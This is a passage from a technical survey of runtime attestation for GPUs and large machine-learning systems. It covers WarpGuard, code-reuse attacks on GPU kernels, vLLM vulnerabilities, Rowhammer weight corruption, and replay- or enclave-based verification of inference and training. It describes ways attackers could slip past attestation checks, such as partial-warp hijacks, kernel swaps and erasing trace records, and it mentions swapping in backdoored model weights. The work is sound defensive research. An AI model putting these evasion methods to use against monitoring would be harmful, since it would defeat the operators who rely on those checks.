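Gu and colleagues write that attacks on the GPU itself, including code injection, typically need direct access to it, so they are most serious once an attacker has broken into the virtual machine. But Guo and colleagues' attacker was an ordinary remote user, and a confidential virtual machine would pass that user's request to the GPU like any other. The GPU's report would be the same before and after the attack.

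*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) proposes a software-only scheme for GPUs without hardware support and tests it on NVIDIA's A100. An SGX enclave on the CPU acts as the verifier. The GPU computes a checksum by reading its memory in a pseudo-random order, and the enclave uses the result to confirm that nobody has modified the kernel. The scheme is meant to protect the computation even when malicious code is running on both processors. Like any load-time check, it does not detect a later hijack, as Lindenmeier and colleagues point out.

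### Five attacks on one robot

Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, designed WarpGuard to attest the path a program takes on both the CPU and the GPU. Their example is a robot whose CPU reads the sensors, chooses a neural network for the situation, launches it on the GPU and steers according to the result. The table lists the five classes of attack they consider.

| Attack | Example | Evidence that should reveal it | What the paper did |
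|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack the CPU program | Overflow a buffer with sensor data | The CPU's path | Collected the path but did not check it |
| Hijack a GPU kernel | Overflow a thread's array | The GPU's path | Detected an attack in a real run |
| Alter a kernel before launch | Patch its code in the CPU's memory | The kernel's hash | Argued that it would work |
| Swap in another genuine kernel | Launch a network that seldom reports obstacles | The hash allowed at that point in the program | Argued that it would work |
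| Change the launch configuration | Reduce the number of threads per block | The block and thread counts | Argued that it would work |

The last three attacks leave the CPU's path unchanged because a kernel is only data to the CPU. A swapped kernel also follows a legal path on the GPU. To detect the swap, the verifier has to know which kernel each call should launch.

WarpGuard therefore makes a record of each launch:

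```
(counter, kernel hash, blocks and threads, (CPU thread, address of the call))
```

Before deployment, the operator combines the control-flow graph of the CPU program with a separate graph for each kernel. Each call that launches a kernel has a policy, which lists the permitted hash and configuration. With simplified addresses, the robot's policies might be:

```
call at 4a10:   detect_obstacles,  8 blocks of 32 threads
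call at 4b80:   recognise_room,    4 blocks of 32 threads
```

If an attacker makes the call at 4a10 launch `recognise_room`, the hash is on the verifier's list but not for that call.

The verifier makes three checks:

1. Each CPU thread follows edges in the CPU program's graph.
2. Each launch matches the policy for its call.
3. The GPU's records follow the graph of the kernel that the launch record names. The counter links these records to the right launch.

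The launch record does not include the kernel's arguments, such as the address of the network's weights. If two networks used the same kernels with different weights, an attacker could swap one for the other by changing that address, and every check would pass.

### One record for a whole warp

A log of every thread's path would be enormous, so WarpGuard exploits the fact that the threads in a warp move together. It inserts a short routine, or hook, at the start of every block in the kernel. The lowest-numbered active thread writes one 16-byte record for the whole warp, and the other threads skip the step. The record contains:

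- the function and the position of the block within it (8 bytes);
- the part of the GPU that is running the warp, and the warp's number (4 bytes);
- the active mask (4 bytes).

Consider a kernel in which each thread replaces a number x with its square root, or with 0 if x is negative:

```
A:  read x; if x is negative, go to C
B:  y = square root of x; go to D
C:  y = 0
D:  store y and finish
```

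Suppose that threads 0 to 7 have negative numbers and threads 8 to 31 do not. The warp diverges after A and rejoins at D, leaving these records:

```
block    active mask    written by
A        ffffffff       thread 0
B        ffffff00       thread 8
C        000000ff       thread 0
D        ffffffff       thread 0
```

This takes 64 bytes. Recording each thread separately would take 96 records, or 1,536 bytes, because each thread passes through three blocks.

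B comes before C in the log, but the graph has no edge from B to C, so the records don't form a single path. The verifier therefore uses the active mask to follow each group of threads separately. When a new group appears, the verifier accepts its first record without checking the edge that led there. When the whole warp rejoins, the prototype skips the check again, because no single edge leads to D from every earlier record.

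Those two exceptions cover every jump in this small kernel, so the verifier confirms that A, B, C and D belong to the kernel but checks none of the edges between them. If B led to another block before D, the verifier would check that edge.

An attacker could exploit the exceptions by overwriting the return addresses of only threads 0 to 7. These eight threads would return to the wrong function, which would change the active mask. Under the rule Lindenmeier and colleagues describe, the verifier would treat the threads' first record in that function as ordinary divergence. A stricter verifier could compare the first record of each group with the block where the warp split.

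The prototype also lets a function return to the instruction after any call that could have reached it, as GuaranTEE does, so it would miss some returns that don't match the actual call.

### Detecting a real hijack

Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced Guo and colleagues' attack on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board for robots and similar devices. The kernel calls a function, `sum1`, which writes to an array without checking the index. The attack writes past the end of the array to overwrite the return address, so `sum1` returns into `sum2`, a function that never runs in an honest execution. The verifier accepted the honest run. In the attacked run, it found a jump from the end of `sum1` to `sum2` that was not in the graph.

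The experimenters had added an unused call to `sum2` so that WarpGuard would put hooks in it. WarpGuard instruments only the kernel and the functions the kernel can reach, so other code leaves no records. Injected code has no hooks either, and Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude it, although it did far more damage than return-oriented programming in the image-classification experiment.

Return-oriented gadgets might also escape detection. They usually start partway through a block, after the hook. The ones that Guo and colleagues used come from library code that the kernel may never call. If a chain of such gadgets changed weights and then returned to the proper place, the trace could look like that of a normal run.

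The rest of the scheme has less experimental support. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave checking CPU paths to existing schemes. Their prototype does not yet apply the launch policies automatically. It prints a list of launches for a person to compare with the expected ones. Nobody has therefore tested all three checks together.

The kernel's hash has a weakness as well. The paper states that it covers all the instruction bytes, so any change to the code would show, but the implementation section describes a hash of each instruction's position and opcode, the part that specifies the operation. If the operands are left out, an attacker could change a constant from 1 to 10 without changing the hash. The prototype also uses FNV-1a, a fast hash function that is not designed to resist deliberate collisions.

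### Who can change the trace?

A GPU has no Secure World to hold the records. WarpGuard's hooks run as part of the kernel and write to a buffer that the kernel can also modify. An attacker who hijacks the kernel could erase the incriminating records before the CPU collects them.

Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this and offer two partial defences. The buffer can be at an unpredictable address, and the operator can make it small so that the GPU sends its records more often. They describe the resulting guarantee as probabilistic rather than cryptographic.

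The paper is inconsistent about where the buffer is. The security discussion puts it in the GPU's own memory, while the prototype description puts it in CPU memory that the GPU can access. CPU memory is not necessarily safer. *GHost in the Shell* (Roh, Choi and colleagues) explains that recent Linux kernels and NVIDIA drivers let GPU kernels access the CPU's memory directly, and presents an attack that starts on the GPU and exploits this access.

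The component that collects and sends the evidence is also exposed to attack. The threat model treats it as trusted, but the prototype runs it in the same process as the CPU program, which an attacker can hijack under that threat model. A finished system would have to move it out of that process.

### The price of a trace

Lindenmeier and colleagues measured WarpGuard with hooks at every block and with hooks only at the start of each function. They used SPECaccel, a set of benchmarks for servers, and eight neural networks prepared with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained models. The table shows how many times longer the work took with WarpGuard than without it.

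| Workload | Hook at every block | Hook at every function |
|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel | 2.4–128 (mean 39.3) | 1.2–113 (mean 26.7) |
| Eight neural networks | 15.5–120 | 1.9–6.9 |

The paper calls these overheads moderate, which is reasonable for some of the networks with function-level hooks. With those hooks, ResNet-50, an image classifier, still handled 82 images per second, enough for a camera that takes 30. With a hook at every block, it handled 20.5. But function-level hooks record less, and a hijacked jump into the middle of a function would not trigger one.

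Most of the overhead comes from the tools that insert the hooks. WarpGuard instruments the CPU program with DynamoRIO and the GPU kernels with NVBit, both while the program runs. In small tests, each tool on its own slowed the program by up to about five times. Replacing WarpGuard's hooks with empty ones saved little time, both in these tests and on SPECaccel.

NVBit also has to disassemble and rewrite each kernel when the program first launches it. For one SPECaccel program that normally finishes in 0.56 seconds, this preparation took 63.7 seconds, so the program ran 128 times slower. Another program launches the same kernel a thousand times and normally takes 17.8 seconds. Its preparation took 0.7 seconds, and it ran 2.4 times slower.

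The volume of records matters too. One benchmark produced 2.52 billion records, about 40 GB. Two of the neural networks produced 1.2 million and 3.2 million records per launch, compared with at most 42,000 for the others. The CPU couldn't forward and check the records from these two networks fast enough, and the networks processed less than one image per second.

Faster instrumentation would therefore help most programs, but the volume of data would still be a problem. Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest that future GPUs could hash the path in hardware, or write the trace directly to CPU memory controlled by the root of trust. Either change would also make the evidence harder to tamper with.

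### Stopping the attack on the GPU

*PIMROP* (2026) notes that GPUs have no deployed defences against code reuse, although researchers have begun to propose some. Santos-Grueiro (2026) built a form of control-flow integrity for GPUs that blocks hijacked jumps, and confusingly also named it WarpGuard.

At each protected call, this system stores the expected return address together with a code computed from a secret key. Before the function returns, it compares the stored address with the actual one and verifies the code. An attacker who overwrites both addresses still can't compute a matching code. For calls through stored addresses, the system checks the destination against a list of destinations allowed for that call. If a check fails, the kernel stops.

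Santos-Grueiro's design checks each thread separately. In a test, it stopped an attack that hijacked only some of the threads in a warp, which Lindenmeier and colleagues' verifier could miss. But GPUs have no protected place to store the design's key, so the design assumes that an attacker can't use a memory bug to read it.

Programs that normally run for at least 50 milliseconds took about nine to ten times as long with these checks. The main version of the system also uses NVBit, and Santos-Grueiro attributes most of the overhead to it. Each part of the check itself added less than 1.3%, which supports Lindenmeier and colleagues' conclusion about their own system. Santos-Grueiro also searched existing GPU programs for functions that save their return address in writable memory. The search found candidates, but it did not show an attacker's data reaching the address in any third-party program.

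A defence can also act earlier, at the faulty memory access. *CuSafe* describes a tool that checks GPU memory accesses as the program runs. The tool slowed 44 programs, including two LLaMA language models, by an average of 13%. An overflow that such a tool stops can't overwrite a return address or the network's weights. A trace of jumps doesn't cover changes to the weights.

A verifier could combine this with WarpGuard's launch record. If the recorded hash belonged to a kernel built with memory checks, the verifier would know that the launched kernel included them. This takes one small record per launch instead of one per block, and the prototype hashes each kernel only once. Launch records without the tracing should add much less overhead, but Lindenmeier and colleagues did not measure this.

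## Could runtime attestation cover a large machine-learning system?

WarpGuard ran on a single robotics board, with one CPU program and one small GPU. A company that trains or serves a large language model runs far more software on far more machines, so attesting its systems raises all the problems from the earlier sections at once.

### What runs on the machines

In a typical language-model server, a Python web server accepts a request, and a native library splits the text into tokens, the short pieces that the model processes. A scheduler combines the request with others into a batch. More Python code then calls a framework such as PyTorch, whose C++ libraries choose the GPU kernels and pass them to the CUDA runtime and the driver. The GPU computes one new token for each request in the batch, and the loop repeats from the scheduler. If the model doesn't fit on one GPU, several GPUs each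 hold a part of it and exchange intermediate results.

A training job begins with a launcher, which starts a Python process for each GPU on every machine. In each step, the processes read a batch of data, run the model on it, work out how each weight should change (the gradient), add up their gradients and update the weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn, 2026) describes a small job of this kind, which trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs in six machines and took 80,957 steps over almost 28 days.

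| Part of the system | Obstacle to attesting its path |
|---|---|
| Python scripts and interpreter | The interpreter's native path reveals little about the scripts |
| Native libraries | They are large, full of indirect calls, and change with every upgrade |
| GPU kernels | The framework may compile some of them during the run |
| Driver and CUDA runtime | WarpGuard trusts them and doesn't attest them |
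| Scheduler | The contents of each batch depend on when requests arrive |
| Other machines | The verifier has to match up records from all of them |

### An interpreter takes the same path for different scripts

Python compiles a script into bytecode, and the interpreter repeatedly reads one bytecode instruction and jumps to the native code for it. A script may contain these instructions in any order, so the interpreter's control-flow graph has to allow every order. A verifier that checks only this graph would therefore accept every script.

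A full log does better, since it lists the jumps to the native routines in order. A verifier that has the scripts could work out which bytecode instructions ran and compare them with the scripts' own control-flow graph. But the log omits the values the instructions worked on. Take these two lines:

```
model = load("approved.safetensors")
model = load("modified.safetensors")
```

They compile to the same instructions and differ only in a piece of text, so the interpreter takes practically the same path for both.

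An attested interpreter could record the script's function calls and their arguments directly, much as the modified Java virtual machine in an earlier section monitored network messages. This record would be shorter and more informative than a native log. But it would not cover what happens inside the C++ libraries that Python calls, which do most of the CPU work in machine learning.

### Two flaws in one inference server

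vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, had two flaws in 2025 that illustrate the difference between the interpreter's path and the script's.

CVE-2025-32444, a publicly catalogued vulnerability, affected installations that used the Mooncake add-on to move data between machines. The server accepted messages in Python's pickle format on every network interface. A pickle message can name a function and its arguments, and Python calls that function while unpacking the message, so an attacker who could reach the port could run any command. The attack corrupts no memory and the interpreter makes only legal jumps, so a shadow stack would not stop it, and a native log checked against the interpreter's graph would look normal. A record of Python function calls would show a call that the server's own code never makes.

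CVE-2025-62164 is a memory error in some versions of vLLM that let users submit a prompt as a sparse tensor, a table of numbers stored as a list of non-zero values and their positions. To expand the table, the server wrote each value at its stated position. The version of PyTorch it used did not check the positions by default, so a false position made the server write outside the table. The advisory says that this could crash the server and potentially let an attacker run code. A control-flow log could reveal the resulting jump if an attacker overwrote a function address, but it might contain no sign of the attack if they overwrote a setting or another user's data.

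### Kernels that don't exist before the run

WarpGuard's verifier needs a control-flow graph for each GPU kernel before the program starts. Lindenmeier and colleagues note that PyTorch and TensorFlow can, in some deployments, generate kernels from Python operations during the run. Such a kernel has no graph or approved hash, and they leave this problem to future work. Ordinary CUDA programs have a milder version of the problem. A program may contain a kernel only in PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA's software translates into machine code at launch. A new driver may translate the same PTX differently, which changes the kernel's hash.

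An operator could compile every kernel in advance and refuse all others, at the price of losing kernels specialised for the inputs that actually arrive. Alternatively, a separate trusted process could do the compiling. For each kernel it would sign a statement such as:

```
(hash of source, hash of compiler, hash of kernel, control-flow graph)
```

The verifier would then have to trust the compiler, which is a large program. The process would also have to be isolated from the Python server, or an attacker in that server could request a signature on any kernel. Even then, the statement would prove only that an approved compiler had produced the kernel. The launch policy would have to cover whether the server should have requested that kernel.

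### How much evidence would there be?

The table below gives illustrative estimates, not measurements. Six of the eight neural networks that Lindenmeier and colleagues tested produced between 1,700 and 42,000 path records per launch, at 16 bytes each. The table assumes 1,000 launches per second on each GPU and 80 bytes for a record of the launch alone: 8 for a counter, 32 for the kernel's hash, 24 for the block and thread counts, and 16 for the CPU thread and the address of the call.

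| Evidence | Per launch | One GPU | 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, 1,700 records | 27 kB | 27 MB/s | 27 GB/s |
| Path, 42,000 records | 672 kB | 672 MB/s | 0.67 TB/s |
| Launch record only | 80 bytes | 80 kB/s | 80 MB/s |

At these rates, a job the size of Open-1B would produce between 3 and 77 petabytes of path records, or about 9 terabytes of launch records. The verifier would receive between 1.7 million and 42 million path records per second from each GPU. ScaRR's verifier, which only looked up hashes and followed a shadow stack, processed about 2 million measurements per second.

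The estimate could be too high or too low. The record counts come from small vision models on a small GPU. The number of records is roughly the number of warps multiplied by the number of blocks each warp enters, so a kernel that runs 8,000 warps through 20 blocks each would produce 160,000 records, about four times the upper figure. The launch rate is also a guess. A model with 32 layers and ten kernels per layer needs 320 launches for each round of token generation, so 1,000 launches per second would allow only about three rounds per second. An interactive service needs many more, although merging several operations into one kernel reduces the number of launches per round. Training uses larger batches and tends to launch fewer, longer kernels.

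Launch records are smaller by a factor of 340 to 8,400 and also compress better. A server launches much the same series of kernels for every token, so a log could keep one copy of the series and a count.

### The path says little about the model

Even a complete and trustworthy path log would leave out what matters most to many users of a language model, namely which model answered them. Suppose a tiny network does the following:

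```
h = W1 · x
h = max(h, 0)
y = W2 · h
```

With x = 2, W1 = 3 and W2 = 1, the result is 6, but if an attacker changes W1 to −3, the result is 0. Both runs launch the same kernels with the same number of threads, and no thread branches because a GPU computes the maximum with a single instruction. A large language model consists mostly of such multiplications and simple functions. Its path depends on its architecture, the number format of its weights and the batch size, but hardly at all on the values of the weights. An attacker could replace a model with a copy trained to insert security holes into code without changing the path. In training, a batch of poisoned text also takes the same path as a harmless batch of equal size.

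The argument has exceptions. A kernel that tested the sign of each number with a branch would produce active masks that depend on the data, as in the square-root example in the previous section, but optimised kernels avoid such branches. Changing the number format, for instance from 16 bits per weight to 4, usually requires different kernels, so launch records would usually reveal a provider that did this to save money. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes through only some parts of the network, and the weights affect which parts those are. The weights also affect the length of an answer. During training, Open-1B's software skipped 10 steps because the gradient was unusually large, and a path log would show that.

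To use these differences, a verifier has to know what the honest model would have done with the same input. In general, it can find out only by running the honest model, and it can then compare the outputs directly, which is a far more sensitive test than comparing paths.

### Bits that change without any program error

Weights can also change without a bug in the server. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs with GDDR6 memory, and it reduced the accuracy of machine-learning models by up to 80%. A single flipped bit can do great damage because it can make a weight far larger. In the 16-bit format FP16, for example, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768.

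*GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that flips bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory a program may access. The attacker can then read and write any GPU memory, including other kernels' code. Error-correcting memory is the usual defence against flipped bits, but *GPUThor* (2026) presents an attack on GPUs that use it.

In all three cases the attacker must run their own kernels on the same GPU. *GPUThor* considers both a cloud that shares a GPU between customers and an unprivileged process on a single-customer machine. These attacks target GDDR6 cards such as NVIDIA's A6000. The largest language models run mostly on data-centre GPUs with a different type of memory, so the results do not apply directly to them.

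The victim's program follows its normal path throughout. The table compares what different kinds of evidence would reveal about the four cases. The last two columns refer to methods described below.

| Case | CPU path log | Launch records | New hash of the weights | Re-running sampled requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle message runs a command | No, unless the log covers Python calls | Only if the attacker launches other kernels | Only if the weights change | Only if answers change |
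| Sparse tensor corrupts memory | If a jump goes to the wrong place | Only if it changes a launch | Only if the weights change | Only if answers change |
| Bit flip damages a weight | No | No | Yes | If the damage affects a sampled answer |
| Page-table attack alters a kernel | No | No | No | If the change affects a sampled answer |

WarpGuard's launch records don't show the altered kernel because the prototype hashes each kernel once and reuses the hash. Its GPU trace probably wouldn't show it either, unless the new code took a path outside the kernel's control-flow graph.

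### Hashing the weights again

A root of trust could hash the weights in GPU memory at intervals. This is a good way to detect bit flips, because a damaged weight normally stays damaged until the server reloads the model. But an attacker who can write to memory at will could restore the original values just before each check.

The closest measurements of overhead come from training. Open-1B's software hashed the complete training state after every step. Hashing took about 6 seconds each time because it ran on the CPU, so the data had to leave the GPU first. On six machines, this lowered throughput by 22%, from 217,000 to 169,000 tokens per second. Donaghy and colleagues expect that hashing on the GPU would remove nearly all of this overhead, but they have not yet done it.

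A server doesn't need to hash so often. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB. Assuming the system can copy and hash 10 GB per second, a check would take 14 seconds, or 0.4% of the time if it ran once an hour. A damaged weight would affect answers for half an hour on average before anyone noticed. The verifier also needs a reference hash for each way of dividing the model among GPUs. A correct hash shows that the right weights are in memory, but a GPU kernel could be reading others, so the launch records would have to include the addresses of the weights.

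### Running an answer again

A verifier can also re-run a sample of the work. The result depends on the code, the weights and the input together, so re-running it covers what a path log leaves out. DIALED did the same for microcontrollers by replaying logged inputs.

Attesting a large machine-learning system is difficult because a GPU may give slightly different results each time it runs the same computation. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order depends on the GPU model, its software and the batch size. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which an inference engine answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers.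 *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites another in which accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9% across 12 hardware and software configurations.

One response is to remove the variation. *Vosti* (2026) defines an inference system as deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampling state always produce bit-for-bit identical scores for the next token. Production systems do not meet this definition when the batch size changes or when they reuse work from an earlier prompt. Kernels that give the same result for every batch size slow matrix multiplication by about 20%, and their results still depend on the type of GPU. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens normally, then recomputes them with a fixed input size and rolls back if they differ.

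Karvonen and colleagues tolerate the variation instead. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the server adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise. Suppose the verifier computes these totals:

```
cat   5.90
dog   5.89
car   4.10
```

If the provider chose "dog", the gap of 0.01 probably comes from rounding. If it chose "car", the gap of 1.80 suggests a different model or setting. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

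In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model whose weights had been reduced to 4 bits. Detecting smaller changes took thousands of tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, the standard version of the method couldn't reliably detect a temperature (which scales the noise) of 1.1 instead of 1.0 if the verifier had to allow for different kinds of GPU. The provider does no extra work, and the verifier can process a finished answer in one pass, which the researchers say is often 3 to 5 times as fast as generating it.

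If an attacker changes a single answer and the verifier re-runs 1% of all answers, the chance of detecting the change is at most 1%. Re-running answers also can't detect an attacker who only copies prompts or weights, because every answer stays correct.

The verifier also needs the model's weights and the user's prompts. Cryptographic proofs could let someone check an inference without repeating it, but they are still very slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports 13.9 hours for one inference with the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. Nearly all of that time went into recomputing the model in whole-number arithmetic. Proving 5 of the computation's 163 parts, together with the cryptographic commitments, took 21 minutes. If the verifier picks the five parts at random, it has about a 3% chance of catching a provider that cheated in one part.

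### Running a training step again

A verifier can't check a training run by repeating it and comparing the final weights. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs from different random starting points end with different, equally valid weights. But if the trainer has committed to a starting state and a sequence of batches, the verifier can reproduce a few steps from that state, apart from rounding differences.

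*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) builds on this to audit fine-tuning, in which a provider adapts an existing model for a client. The provider records a hash of each step, saves a checkpoint every few steps, and seals the record before the auditor picks random steps to check. For each one, the auditor restores the last checkpoint before it and repeats the computation on the same type of GPU with the same software. A difference of even one bit counts as a failure, so the provider has to use kernels that always add in the same order. With a model of 7 billion weights, these kernels and the recording made training 13% to 50% slower, and the kernels caused nearly all of the slowdown.

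Xia and colleagues planted three faults in a 100-step training run and drew ten steps at random to audit. The auditor accepted the first seven of these and rejected the eighth, for which the provider had reported an update of size zero instead of 0.085. By then the audit had taken 145 seconds, or 40% of the training time, because checking one step may require repeating several earlier ones.

Sampling is weak against rare cheating. If the auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the chance of drawing a false step is as follows:

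| False steps | Chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 41% |

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by checking more often where the reported figures looked unusual. Compared with purely random checks, this cut the audit time by 49% or 67% when the provider had tampered with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. When the provider had skipped updates, the audit took 38% longer. They calculated these times using the locations of the faults, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

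Donaghy and colleagues go further by making every training step of Open-1B reproducible on different hardware, including ordinary CPUs and Apple computers. Their library fixes the order of every sum and computes each random number from the seed and its position. A volunteer can then replay one step, so many volunteers could cover the whole run. On six machines, training took about five times as long as with optimised PyTorch. Partly for this reason, the model was trained on a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and does worse on benchmarks. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces a GPU's arithmetic on a CPU, so an auditor wouldn't need the same GPU.

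Replay proves that a step followed the declared recipe, so every step passes even if the declared data contains a poisoned document. Donaghy and colleagues argue that the public can at least inspect the declared data, because nobody could have used any other data.

### Signing what a model is and does

Enclaves can attest properties of a model without repeating any work. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) run a measuring script inside an Intel SGX enclave. For an answer O that a model M gives to an input I, the enclave signs:

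```
Sign(hash of M, hash of I, hash of O)
```

Other enclaves sign statements that a model was trained on a particular dataset, or that it has a certain accuracy on a test set. A verifier can combine these statements to conclude, for instance, that an answer came from a model with a known accuracy. The largest model tested had 14.7 million weights. *PAL\*M* (2026) says that Laminator doesn't scale to large language models. *PAL\*M* extends the idea to confidential virtual machines with GPUs, and to training sets too large for protected memory.

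*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) applies the same principle to safety tests. A model's owner and an auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, so neither has to show its files to the other. The enclave runs the auditor's test on the owner's model and signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The enclave that later serves users compares its model's hash with the signed one.

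Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights on a CPU, because the enclaves they used have no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. By the paper's prices, $5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches ordinary CPU inference. They expect an overhead of about 5 times with GPUs that support confidential computing, which they didn't test.

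These signatures are trustworthy only if the enclave's code behaves correctly after it starts. If a malicious prompt hijacks the code inside the enclave, the attacker can get a false statement signed by the hardware, and that statement will still carry the hash of the approved code.

### The case for attesting a few small parts

In a large system, control-flow attestation could plausibly cover the few native programs that the other evidence depends on, while checks with less overhead cover the rest.

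The best candidate for runtime attestation is the code that handles keys, which decrypts the weights when a server starts and signs statements about answers. It can be small, it needs no GPU, and it has few legitimate paths. HPCCFA's design locks an enclave's output until another enclave has checked the path, so a signature from a hijacked signing program would not be released. The performance counters that Pott and colleagues used worked well only for short stretches of code, which are easier to find in a signing program than in PyTorch. GuaranTEE slowed a certificate-signing service by about 5%, although it probably did not cover the cryptographic library.

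The launcher runs for seconds at the start of a job that may last weeks, so even a tenfold slowdown would be negligible. Its inputs are a configuration file, a list of hashes and a few arguments. The device could log all of them, and the verifier could rerun the launcher on them.

A small proxy at the network boundary could check every message that enters or leaves. Evidence of the proxy's execution path would show that no message had skipped the check. A thief has to send out the weights or the prompts, so this check matters for theft, which re-running answers can't detect. A verifier could combine the proxy's records with launch records for the GPU.

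### The case against the effort

An operator worried about hijacked programs can prevent many hijacks with less effort than attesting the programs' execution paths would take. Replacing pickle with a data-only format removes the risk that loading a file will run code hidden in it. A parser written in a memory-safe language would check the positions in a sparse tensor, and many server processors already support shadow stacks. A team could also write a small proxy or signing program in a memory-safe language and test it thoroughly, which leaves less for attestation to find.

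Partial coverage also leaves out the Python server, which must handle users' prompts in readable form and controls what the GPU does. An attacker who takes over the server can alter answers while the launcher, the signing code and the proxy all follow legal paths. The proxy would stop crude data theft, but not theft that hid the data in ordinary answers. The signing code would sign whatever answer the server gave it, unless it sat close enough to the GPU to receive the answer directly.

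Runtime attestation would also need frequent upkeep, because inference software changes often and each release needs new control-flow graphs, hashes and launch policies. An error in any of them could stop a service that is working properly. Many threats to a large machine-learning system don't involve a hijacked program. For example, an employee with legitimate access can load the wrong weights, or a thief can log in as an administrator with a stolen password.

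For most of the system, launch records and sampled re-runs therefore seem more worthwhile than path logs. They add less overhead, and re-runs can reveal changes in the weights. The case for path logs is stronger for the signing code, because a false signature from it would undermine every other kind of evidence, and re-running the model would not reveal a stolen key.
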